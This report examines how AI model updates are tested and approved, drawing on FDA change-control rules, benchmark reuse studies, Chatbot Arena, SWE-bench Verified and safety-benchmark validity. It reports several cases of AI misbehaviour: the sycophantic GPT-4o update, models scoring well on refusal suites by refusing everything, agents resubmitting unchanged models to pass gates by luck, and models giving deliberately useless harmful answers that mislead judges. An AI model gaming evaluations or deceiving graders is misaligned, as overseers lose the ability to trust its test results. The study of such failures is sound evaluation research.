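A model can also get steadily worse even when every test uses fresh data and gives the right answer. Regulators often accept an update that is slightly worse in some respect, perhaps because it is cheaper or better at something else. The largest loss they accept is called a *non-inferiority margin*. Suppose the margin is 3 points, a model scores 90, and each update loses 2 points. If the tester compares each update with the last approved version, every update passes, and after ten updates the model scores 70. Drug researchers call this decline *bio-creep*, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the previous one.

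Comparing every update with the original model stops the decline at the second update, which fails because its score of 86 is 4 points below the original. But if a model started at 70 and has since improved to 90, an update that scores 67 would still pass.

Feng and colleagues simulated both rules in a 2019 study. They judged a diagnostic program by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. In the first scenario, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

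They also designed a stricter rule, which compares each proposal with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest. It has an error budget too, which allows an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds. Each proposal's tests use part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the tests are more than 15 rounds old.

The table shows sensitivity, in per cent, for three of the scenarios. Specificity was nearly the same.

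| Approval rule | Proposals slowly get worse (final) | Proposals rise and fall (final) | Proposals improve quickly (average over time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |

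Each of the two simple rules failed in one scenario. Comparing proposals with the last approved version let the program lose 7 points when the proposals slowly got worse. Comparing them with the original prevented that, but when the proposals' quality rose and fell, this rule approved more than 40 of them, many worse than versions it had approved before. The strict rule did well in both scenarios, but as the last column shows, patients waited longer for each improvement and average sensitivity over the period was about 2 points lower than under the simpler rules.

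The strict rule's guarantee covers only 15 rounds at a time. Over 150 rounds, the same limit would permit about two bad approvals. Feng and colleagues tried to improve on this by giving a developer extra budget for each version that is clearly superior to the last such version. They required clear superiority because a developer could otherwise earn budget by switching back and forth between two equally good models. But they conclude that neither version of their rule can control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing average performance over time. They suggest that a developer who wants both lasting error control and fast approval may need more than an automatic rule. For example, experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with the rule handling updates in between.

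Unlike the ability gate in the searches by Chen and colleagues, a non-inferiority test requires the developer to show that any loss is smaller than the margin. Suppose the old and new models get the same score on 200 items but different results on 10% of them. At 95% confidence, the new model could still be up to 3.7 points worse, so it would fail a test with a 3-point margin. The test would need about 300 items to give an equally good model an even chance of passing.

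### What the FDA wants in a change plan

According to Al-Faruque's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026), US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to authorise device updates in advance since 2022. A maker includes a *predetermined change control plan* in its application and can then release updates that follow the plan without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), calls for a plan that describes the changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

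The FDA's December 2024 version describes what the methods part, called the modification protocol, should contain. Test data should be "sequestered", meaning that the software's developers can't use them. The maker should explain how the data will stay sequestered through each round of retraining, and how newer cases will replace old ones as patients and equipment change. A maker who plans to reuse test data should also explain what will prevent the developers from learning too much about the data and the results. The FDA leaves the method to the maker, and an error budget with pass-or-fail feedback would be a good one.

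The protocol should also set the performance measures, statistical tests and pass criteria before the maker tests any update. If an update fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. Changing an authorised plan generally requires a new application, so a maker can't simply loosen the criteria after a poor result.

One exception could be abused. A maker may rerun a failed test if an investigation finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. That is sensible if, for instance, a file was corrupted. But a maker who investigates only failures gets extra chances to pass by luck, much like the agents who resubmitted unchanged models in the study by Chen and colleagues. A reviewer would need a record of every run to notice this.

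To limit gradual decline, the FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the last modified version. This prevents performance from falling far below the original, but it doesn't protect later improvements. With a 3-point margin, a model that had risen from 70 to 90 could fall back to 68 in 2-point steps, because every step would pass both comparisons. Also comparing each update with the best version so far would prevent this.

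One of the FDA's examples sets a margin for sensitivity only against the original device. The maker of a hospital patient monitor wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The maker must show a significant reduction in false alarms while sensitivity to real emergencies stays within a set margin of the original device's. If an earlier update had raised sensitivity well above the original level, a later update could lose that gain and still meet this criterion.

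Other countries may soon adopt similar rules. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which describes good acceptance criteria as quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. Neither this document nor the FDA's guidance is binding, and both leave the numbers to the maker and the regulator.

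### Using test cases more than once

The FDA gives more concrete advice on reuse in the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on software that points out possible abnormalities in medical images. The agency discourages repeated use of test cases and prefers new ones whenever the maker has retrained the software. But it recognises that cases are hard to get, and it recommends these controls for a maker who wants to reuse them:

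- Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that keeps growing.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how many times each case can be used.
- Retire cases from outdated equipment or procedures.
- Let nobody outside the assessment team see the cases or anything beyond summary results.
- Log every use of the data, including who used them, under what conditions and with what results.
- Recruit new doctors for each study in which doctors read the images.

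The log should cover results that the maker never reported to the agency, and it should help show that the maker had finished the software before testing it.

The maker should then report results separately for cases used before and cases never used. Suppose that a program is right on 88% of 300 old cases and 81% of 100 new ones. The 7-point gap suggests that the program has become tuned to the old cases, but its standard error is about 4.4 points, so chance could explain it. The FDA acknowledges that such estimates are less precise but still regards the direction of the difference as useful evidence. A small gap would suggest only that the program isn't tuned to the particular old cases. It could still be tuned to the hospitals that supplied both sets, since it would then score well on both.

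### Applying the rules to general-purpose models

A developer of general-purpose models could adopt most of these procedures today. It could set release criteria before testing, keep the test items away from the training teams, log every run, and report results on old and new items separately. It could also compare each release with both the previous version and the best earlier one.

An error budget with pass-or-fail answers would suit deciding whether to release a model, but it would be of little use during the search, when developers want to rank hundreds of candidates. In the 2022 simulations by Feng and colleagues, the ordinary developer explored changes on separate data and submitted one only if it seemed to have at least an even chance of passing. Google DeepMind's split between development and assurance evaluations would allow developers to take the same approach.

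Such a gate would be harder to apply to a model with many important behaviours, though. A diagnostic program may have two main measures, but a chatbot's developer might need to show that an update hasn't made it worse on any of ten. If a good update has a 90% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. The developer would need larger test sets or wider margins, and wider margins allow more decline.

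Other parts of the medical approach depend on conditions that general-purpose models don't meet. The first is a trustworthy reference answer for each test case. A biopsy can settle whether a patient had cancer, but a chatbot's honesty has no equivalent test, and the grader is often another language model. Medical reference answers can also be wrong, so the FDA asks device makers whether errors in those answers are independent of the device's errors or tend to coincide with them. Errors could easily coincide when one language model grades another, since the grader may accept the same misleading answers that the graded model tends to produce. An error budget would then limit the chance of approving a model that the grader scores lower, but not necessarily the chance of approving a less honest one.

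The statistical guarantees also assume that test cases are random draws from the population the product will serve. The maker of a medical device can describe that population and collect cases from it. Chatbot users change what they ask as the model changes, and some look for requests that will make it misbehave. A random sample of real conversations would represent ordinary use for a while but would contain few of the most determined attacks.

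When the population changes, even a strict approval rule can do worse than never updating the model. In one of the 2019 simulations, the proposals were worse than the current model on average but looked better at certain times. The strict rule approved some of them, and average sensitivity over the period was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a rule that adjusts its caution based on recent results and can withhold a prediction when no model seems reliable. It guarantees a limit on the average loss, but only if the population changes gradually and the tester keeps receiving new cases with correct answers.

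Finally, a change plan covers only updates that keep the device within its original intended use. In another version of the FDA's patient monitor example, the retrained software can predict emergencies before they begin. The maker wants to advertise this, but the plan doesn't cover it, even though the device has only become more useful. New abilities are the usual reason for releasing a new general-purpose model, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. The medical approach would be easier to apply to a narrower product built on one of these models, such as an assistant that answers bank customers' questions about their accounts. The bank could sample real questions, check the answers against its records and say in advance which changes would make the assistant a different product.

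## Evidence from heavily reused benchmarks and released models

For almost ten years, image recognition researchers tuned their models on the same two public test sets, with no error budget and no limit on feedback. Scores on those test sets did not become worthless, as they would have if adaptive reuse usually did as much damage as the worst-case bounds allow. This is the strongest evidence that reuse often does little harm.

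### New images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

ImageNet asks a model to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 asks it to sort very small images into ten. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test images for both by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to confirm the categories. They then used 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images to test models from a decade of research.

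Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking barely changed. The table shows some of the ImageNet results.

| Model | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
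| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The highest-scoring models tended to lose the least accuracy on the new test sets, although they should have lost the most if researchers had gradually tuned their models to the particular images in the old ones. Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the original ImageNet images went with 1.1 additional points on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7.

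Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply a little harder. To test this, they assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, changing only how often workers had to agree that an image belonged in its category. This change alone moved average accuracy by about 14 points. Compared with the original test set, accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that best matched the original rate of agreement, 3.2 points lower on a set with more agreement, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most.

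Selection might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out would probably require new items drawn from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's prediction competitions usually split each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Participants see their public score after every submission, while the private score stays hidden until the end and decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. When the split is random, even inflation that affects all submissions equally would raise public scores above private ones.

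The competitions showed very little inflation. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average differences were centred on zero and mostly within 2 points either way. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each had either a very small test set or a split that wasn't properly random. One of these five took all its data from seven people.

The best submissions are the most heavily selected, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% separately. In the four largest competitions, one of which had 35,000 submissions, public and private scores for this group differed by about a point at most. Small gaps between the two scores were more common than chance should produce, particularly near the top, so some overfitting probably occurred. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting.

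Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks because chance alone can move submissions many places between the public and private leaderboards when many are almost equally good. Their results therefore support the accuracy of the scores but provide less evidence about whether the best submission won.

### Why reuse did so little damage

The size of the test sets explains much of this. ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 images, so the score of a model that gets 75.6% right has a standard error of only 0.19 points. By the earlier formula, the best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would score about 0.6 points too high on ImageNet and almost 10 points too high on a 200-item suite. Adaptive searches can inflate scores more, but they also have less luck to exploit when the test set is larger.

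Similarity between models also reduces the effect of reusing a test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong about the same image 85% of the time on average. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would agree 62% of the time. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the models' errors, which would cut the inflation in the best score by more than a third.

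Mania and colleagues also prove error bounds that account for similarity between models. With the ordinary bound, researchers can measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one point on ImageNet if they choose the models in advance. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Models also stayed similar in two large automated searches on CIFAR-10. A search over training changes to a single base model may well have the same protection, though the protection would presumably weaken if the search favoured unusual ideas.

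A third reason is the number of possible answers per question. In the coin-flipping attack described earlier, an attacker learns from answer sheets that beat chance by luck. With 50,000 two-choice questions, such a sheet typically beats chance by about 110 questions. With 1,000 choices per question, the figure is about 7, so each lucky sheet reveals much less. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers.

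Feldman and colleagues also tried to overfit to ImageNet on purpose. Their best attack started from a good model and reduced the task to choosing between the model's two most likely answers for each image. After 5,000 submissions, it had inflated the score by about 3 points. They think a well-intentioned researcher is unlikely to do something so elaborate by accident.

Behaviour suites mostly lack this protection. An item that tests refusal has in effect two answers, refusing and complying, and the developer knows which one earns the point. In their jailbreak searches, Chen and colleagues found, without relying on luck, that a model that refuses everything scores well.

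### Surviving rankings and failing pass marks

A certificate usually depends on a pass mark, but a model that passes on one test set may fail on another built by nearly the same procedure. On ImageNet, at least 30 of the models scored above 75% on the original images, but none did on the new ones. A buyer who required 75% would have accepted or rejected any of those models depending on which test set the seller used. Writing an honesty suite requires many more judgements than labelling photographs, so two versions of such a suite could easily differ by as much.

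The ImageNet ranking changed little on the new test set partly because the models' original scores varied so widely, from 21% to 83%. Near the top, where the original scores were less than half a point apart, the first-placed model fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first. After several rounds of selection, a developer's candidates are more like these closely scored models than like the full list.

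Both studies also used new items of the same kind as the old ones. That is a nearly complete check on an ImageNet score, which is meant to measure only how well a model labels photographs like these. A score on an honesty suite is meant to predict behavior in conversations that look nothing like the suite, and a suite-specific gain would also appear on new items of the same kind. The image and Kaggle results are good evidence against large inflation from luck on big test sets, but they can't show that a model which passes an honesty suite is honest.

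### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Language models provide more worrying cases, though the problems differ between them. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their direct comparisons. Since visitors keep asking new questions, the Arena should be harder to overfit than a fixed suite.

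In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many private variants on the Arena and did not have to publish all the scores. In the three months before it released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 variants, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision models. Google tested ten in the same period. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on the Arena.

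To see how much a developer could gain by choosing which score to publish, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is noise, but a developer who could choose would publish the higher one. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

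Estimates differ on how much testing more variants helps. Singh and colleagues give the result of their simulation as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena puts the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The earlier formula gives a similar answer. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high, and the best of 27 about 13. That could raise a model a few places where scores are as close together as they were around Cohere's.

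LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates this luck from real differences between variants. The note argues that if one variant is truly better, helping the developer find it is part of a benchmark's purpose. Luck also fades as new visitors vote on the published model. Both points are right, but a variant that voters prefer may be better only at pleasing Arena voters, and new votes from the same kind of visitor would not reveal that.

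Singh and colleagues tried to measure such a suite-specific gain by training three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena. The win rate rose to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training material, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. They conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena.

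The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, with no human votes. MMLU measures a different skill, so a model could get better at answering open questions without scoring higher on it. A held-out suite of open questions from other users would have been a fairer test. The experiment also concerns training on Arena data rather than choosing among variants. Private testing does make such data easier to collect. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of the Arena's questions they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

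Selection was therefore the main problem with the published scores, and luck probably accounts for a modest part of any gain. Outsiders can't tell how much for a particular model, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' scores. They want LMArena to publish every score and limit each developer to about three variants at a time. LMArena instead planned that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes. That would remove most of the luck, but readers would still not know how the other variants scored.

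### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified suffered from faulty tasks and contamination. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a description of a bug in a real open-source program. The model must repair the code, and hidden tests check the repair. The benchmark mattered for safety as well as marketing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to do such tasks as a key component of one of the risk levels the company used to assess how far its models could act autonomously.

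In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a particular function name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description.

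The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the fault rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. A perfect programmer who could solve none of the faulty tasks would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, which left little room for skill to raise it.

Contamination can also raise the score. The programs and their histories are public, so models can learn the original repairs during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't call for, and the model's written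 reasoning showed that it had learned about the option from the program's release notes during training.

Flawed tests and contamination made each other worse. When tests require a detail that the task doesn't state, a capable model with no memory of the task fails, while a contaminated model may pass. As models solve more of the sound tasks, memory can account for a growing share of any further gain. But OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added, and its evidence doesn't show that contamination caused every recent gain.

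Selection seems to have mattered less here. Xu and colleagues' correction for the leader's luck was only 0.9 points, although it leaves out private candidates. New tasks drawn from the same faulty pool would have corrected for that luck but would still have included bad tests. Bad tests remained even though three experts had reviewed each task before the benchmark's release, which suggests that an auditor should examine the items that good models fail as well as the final score.

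### An experiment on contamination

OpenAI's audit shows that models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this changed their scores. To measure such an effect directly, Divyansh Singh created 2,048 programming tasks for *LeakScale* (2026). In each task, the model had to choose one of four values, and the correct value depended on an invented fact that the model could not work out through programming skill.

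Singh divided the tasks for each programming language into two balanced halves and trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half. Singh could then score every task on a version that had seen its answer and on one that had not, so differences in task difficulty could not explain the result. The last two columns of the table show the gain, in percentage points, after Singh reworded the tasks or renamed their data fields.

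| Model and programming language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain | Gain when reworded | Gain with new field names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Contamination caused these gains, since the experiment didn't select among candidates by score and kept only tasks with exactly one correct answer. Rewording barely changed the gains, so an auditor who paraphrases an old suite can't assume that the new version is free of contamination. Fresh items need different answers or different underlying problems.

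The sizes of the gains don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, because these models could only guess without the facts, while models can solve many items on a real benchmark by skill. Each fact also appeared many times in a short, targeted round of training, whereas a leaked benchmark may appear only once or twice among trillions of words. Divyansh Singh trained only one version for each combination of half, model and programming language, so the margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

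### A GPT-4o update that passed its gates

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had a different problem, because none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI says it reviewed the update with standard test sets, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a user trial. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

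OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models' behaviour discouraged it, but nobody had made it an explicit part of the hands-on testing. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and a trial in which users seemed to like the model. It chose to launch and later called this the wrong decision.

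The user trial was not fully independent of the training. One of the training changes had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial also used those ratings, along with direct comparisons and usage patterns. A model that had learned to please people in the short term would do well on all three measures. In its first explanation, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

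OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions even when the metrics look good, and planned an optional early trial to collect direct feedback from users. These changes are sensible, and giving more weight to human judgement is probably the most useful for catching faults that nobody has thought to measure. But the new sycophancy tests will also become gates, so an auditor will eventually need a different test of sycophancy.

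## Whether safety suites measure what they name

A company with a suite called "sycophancy" or "honesty" can still miss that behaviour if the items or the scorer capture something else. For example, an honesty suite might mostly measure how often a model declines to answer, and neither fresh items nor an error budget would reveal that.

Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence before they accept that a test measures what its name says. Suppose a bank uses an honesty suite to help choose a chatbot. The suite has good *coverage* if its items include the main ways a chatbot could mislead customers, such as making false statements, omitting warnings and claiming to have made payments it didn't make. It shows *agreement* if models that do well on it also do well on a different honesty test. It shows *separation* if its scores don't just reflect some other property, such as general ability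 or a tendency to refuse requests. It has *predictive value* if models that score higher later mislead fewer of the bank's customers.

The bank cares most about whether test scores predict serious failures, but this is hard to establish because such failures are rare. If one model seriously misleads 1 customer in 1,000 and another misleads 2 in 1,000, the bank would have to check about 23,000 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The main measurement studies of 2026 rely on the other kinds of evidence, which require only the test and its results.

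Agreement and separation also require models whose scores differ, because scores that barely vary are hard to correlate with anything. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched together. The survey also cites *Measuring what Matters*, which found that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

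### What sixteen benchmarks leave out

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined 16 benchmarks to see which aspects of a conversation they score. Two trained coders rated each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on eight aspects, such as whether it gives credit for asking about an unclear request. The coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

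None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions or citing evidence. Only τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools under a company's policies, received partial credit for letting users steer how the model works.

Some of these zeros are unsurprising, because MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard test knowledge and reasoning rather than conversation. The eight aspects come mainly from research on how people use computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that another research tradition would produce a different audit. A gap in coverage matters to an auditor only if the certificate makes a claim about the missing aspect. Such a gap would matter a great deal for a medical assistant whose users are supposed to verify doses.

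Realistic questions don't guarantee good coverage. Arena-Hard takes its questions from Chatbot Arena, but the coders gave it partial credit on only one aspect, compared with four for Chatbot Arena. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but scores a single response in each, which leaves out most of the conversation.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether the missing aspect depends on the model alone. They collected 180 conversations with three models under four sets of instructions, and coders rated them without knowing which instructions the model had received. Instructions to help the user check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's rating on that aspect from 0.42 to 2, the maximum. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four sets. Testing a model without the product's instructions could therefore badly underestimate one product and be about right for another. But each model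 had only about 15 conversations per set of instructions, so the study could have missed a small effect on GPT-4o.

### Which safety scores rise and fall together

For agreement and separation, the largest study is by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They ran 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, gives each model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each item $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which is how sharply the item separates models of different ability. The chance that the model passes the item is

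$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing that item. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 88% if the item's discrimination is 2, but only to 62% if it is 0.5. "Passing" means giving the response the benchmark rewards, so "ability" is just the tendency to give such responses.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated every model's ability on each benchmark separately, then looked for groups of benchmarks on which the models' abilities rise and fall together. They found and named three such groups.

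| Benchmark | Stated purpose | Scorer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
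| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Automatic text-comparison model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text match | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Text match | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, as two tests of the same property should. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. But the five benchmarks described as refusal tests fall into three different groups. Do-Not-Answer is in a group with TruthfulQA that is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). Someone who chose a refusal test by its name could easily pick one that ranks models differently from HarmBench.

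The table suggests that the type of scorer could also explain the groups. All four benchmarks in the first group use language models as judges, both in the third use text matching, and the remaining two use other automatic methods. AdvBench and Health-ORSC might agree partly because their scorers match the same phrases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the scorer that each benchmark prescribes, so their analysis can't separate the effect of the scorer from that of the items. Rescoring all the answers with one judge would help show which matters more.

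The number of groups is also uncertain. One underlying ability explains 47% of the variance between models, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The statistical criteria mostly favour three, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't clearly decide between two and three with the 134 models in this part of the analysis. The evidence against a single "safety" ability is much stronger.

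They also show that about ten items, chosen one at a time to suit the model, can reproduce the scores of several full benchmarks at 1–3% of the cost. They suggest using such short tests to compare training changes. Using them as a gate would be risky, because the items were chosen for how well they separate existing models, and a developer who selected training changes on so few items would give each item's quirks far more weight. A short test also inherits any fault in what the full benchmark measures.

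### What a HarmBench score adds up

A single benchmark can mix several properties too. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 models' results on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Four of the leaderboard's datasets plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Models pass an average of 92% to 94% of items on three of them and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench, so only HarmBench still separates the models well.

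If the HarmBench score reflected a single tendency to refuse, one ability per model should be enough to predict which items each model passes. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. Their best method with one ability per model gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 72%. The figure rose to 77% when each model had separate abilities for direct requests, requests within a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The three-ability version predicted better in all five random splits of the data.

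The copyright items differ most from the rest. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, but copyright ability correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on having memorised it. A model that never learned a song's lyrics can pass an item that asks for them even if it doesn't refuse.

These items make up 100 of the 398. One model could fail only these, while another passes them but complies with 100 of the other 298 harmful requests. Both would score about 75%, but only the second would worry a buyer who cares about weapons or cybercrime.

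The case for splitting the non-copyright items is weaker, because using separate abilities for direct and contextual requests raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%. The version of HarmBench in the eight-benchmark study had 296 items, which suggests that it left out the copyright items. If so, its correlation of 0.89 with SORRY-Bench may not apply to the HarmBench score on HELM Safety.

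Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall HarmBench ability. If only that ability mattered, both groups should pass each item equally often, but their pass rates differed significantly on 13 items. Matching the models on the three narrower abilities left only one item with a significant difference. The overall score probably combined different behaviours, though matching on narrower abilities can also hide real differences between developers. The comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

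A refusal score depends on the judge as well as the items. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) reports that some leading models answer harmful requests dishonestly even when they have other options. If a model replies with a convincing recipe that wouldn't work, a judge who reads only the text may record the answer as dangerous, which would make the model look both more dangerous and more honest than it is.

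### Faults in the validity checks

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) examines a more modest question, whether a score responds to the model under test at all. The study used SimpleAudit, a tool in which one language model questions the target and another judges the conversation. Across eight Norwegian scenarios, it compared ordinary models with altered copies that had lost their refusal behaviour. With reliable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model outscored a randomly chosen run of its altered copy at least 89% of the time.

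A model with safeguards is easy to tell from one without, and a buyer will rarely choose between the two. Gautam and colleagues state that this contrast doesn't establish construct validity for public services in Norway. They also measured how strongly each part of the setup affects the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the target model's effect was 0.52, the auditor's 0.28 and the judge's 0.25. When they added a frontier model as auditor and judge, the auditor's effect rose to 0.39. Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues used, passed the same checks, but a different auditor might still have produced different comparisons.

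Gautam and colleagues' repeatability check is less reassuring than it looks. For ordinary models, a single run's score was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, while a nine-run average was only 0.9 points away. But those nine runs are among the ten, so the two averages are bound to be close. If the runs are independent, the same figures imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for a ten-run average and 5 points for the difference between two models. They want to detect differences of 5 to 20 points, and the smaller ones could easily be noise.

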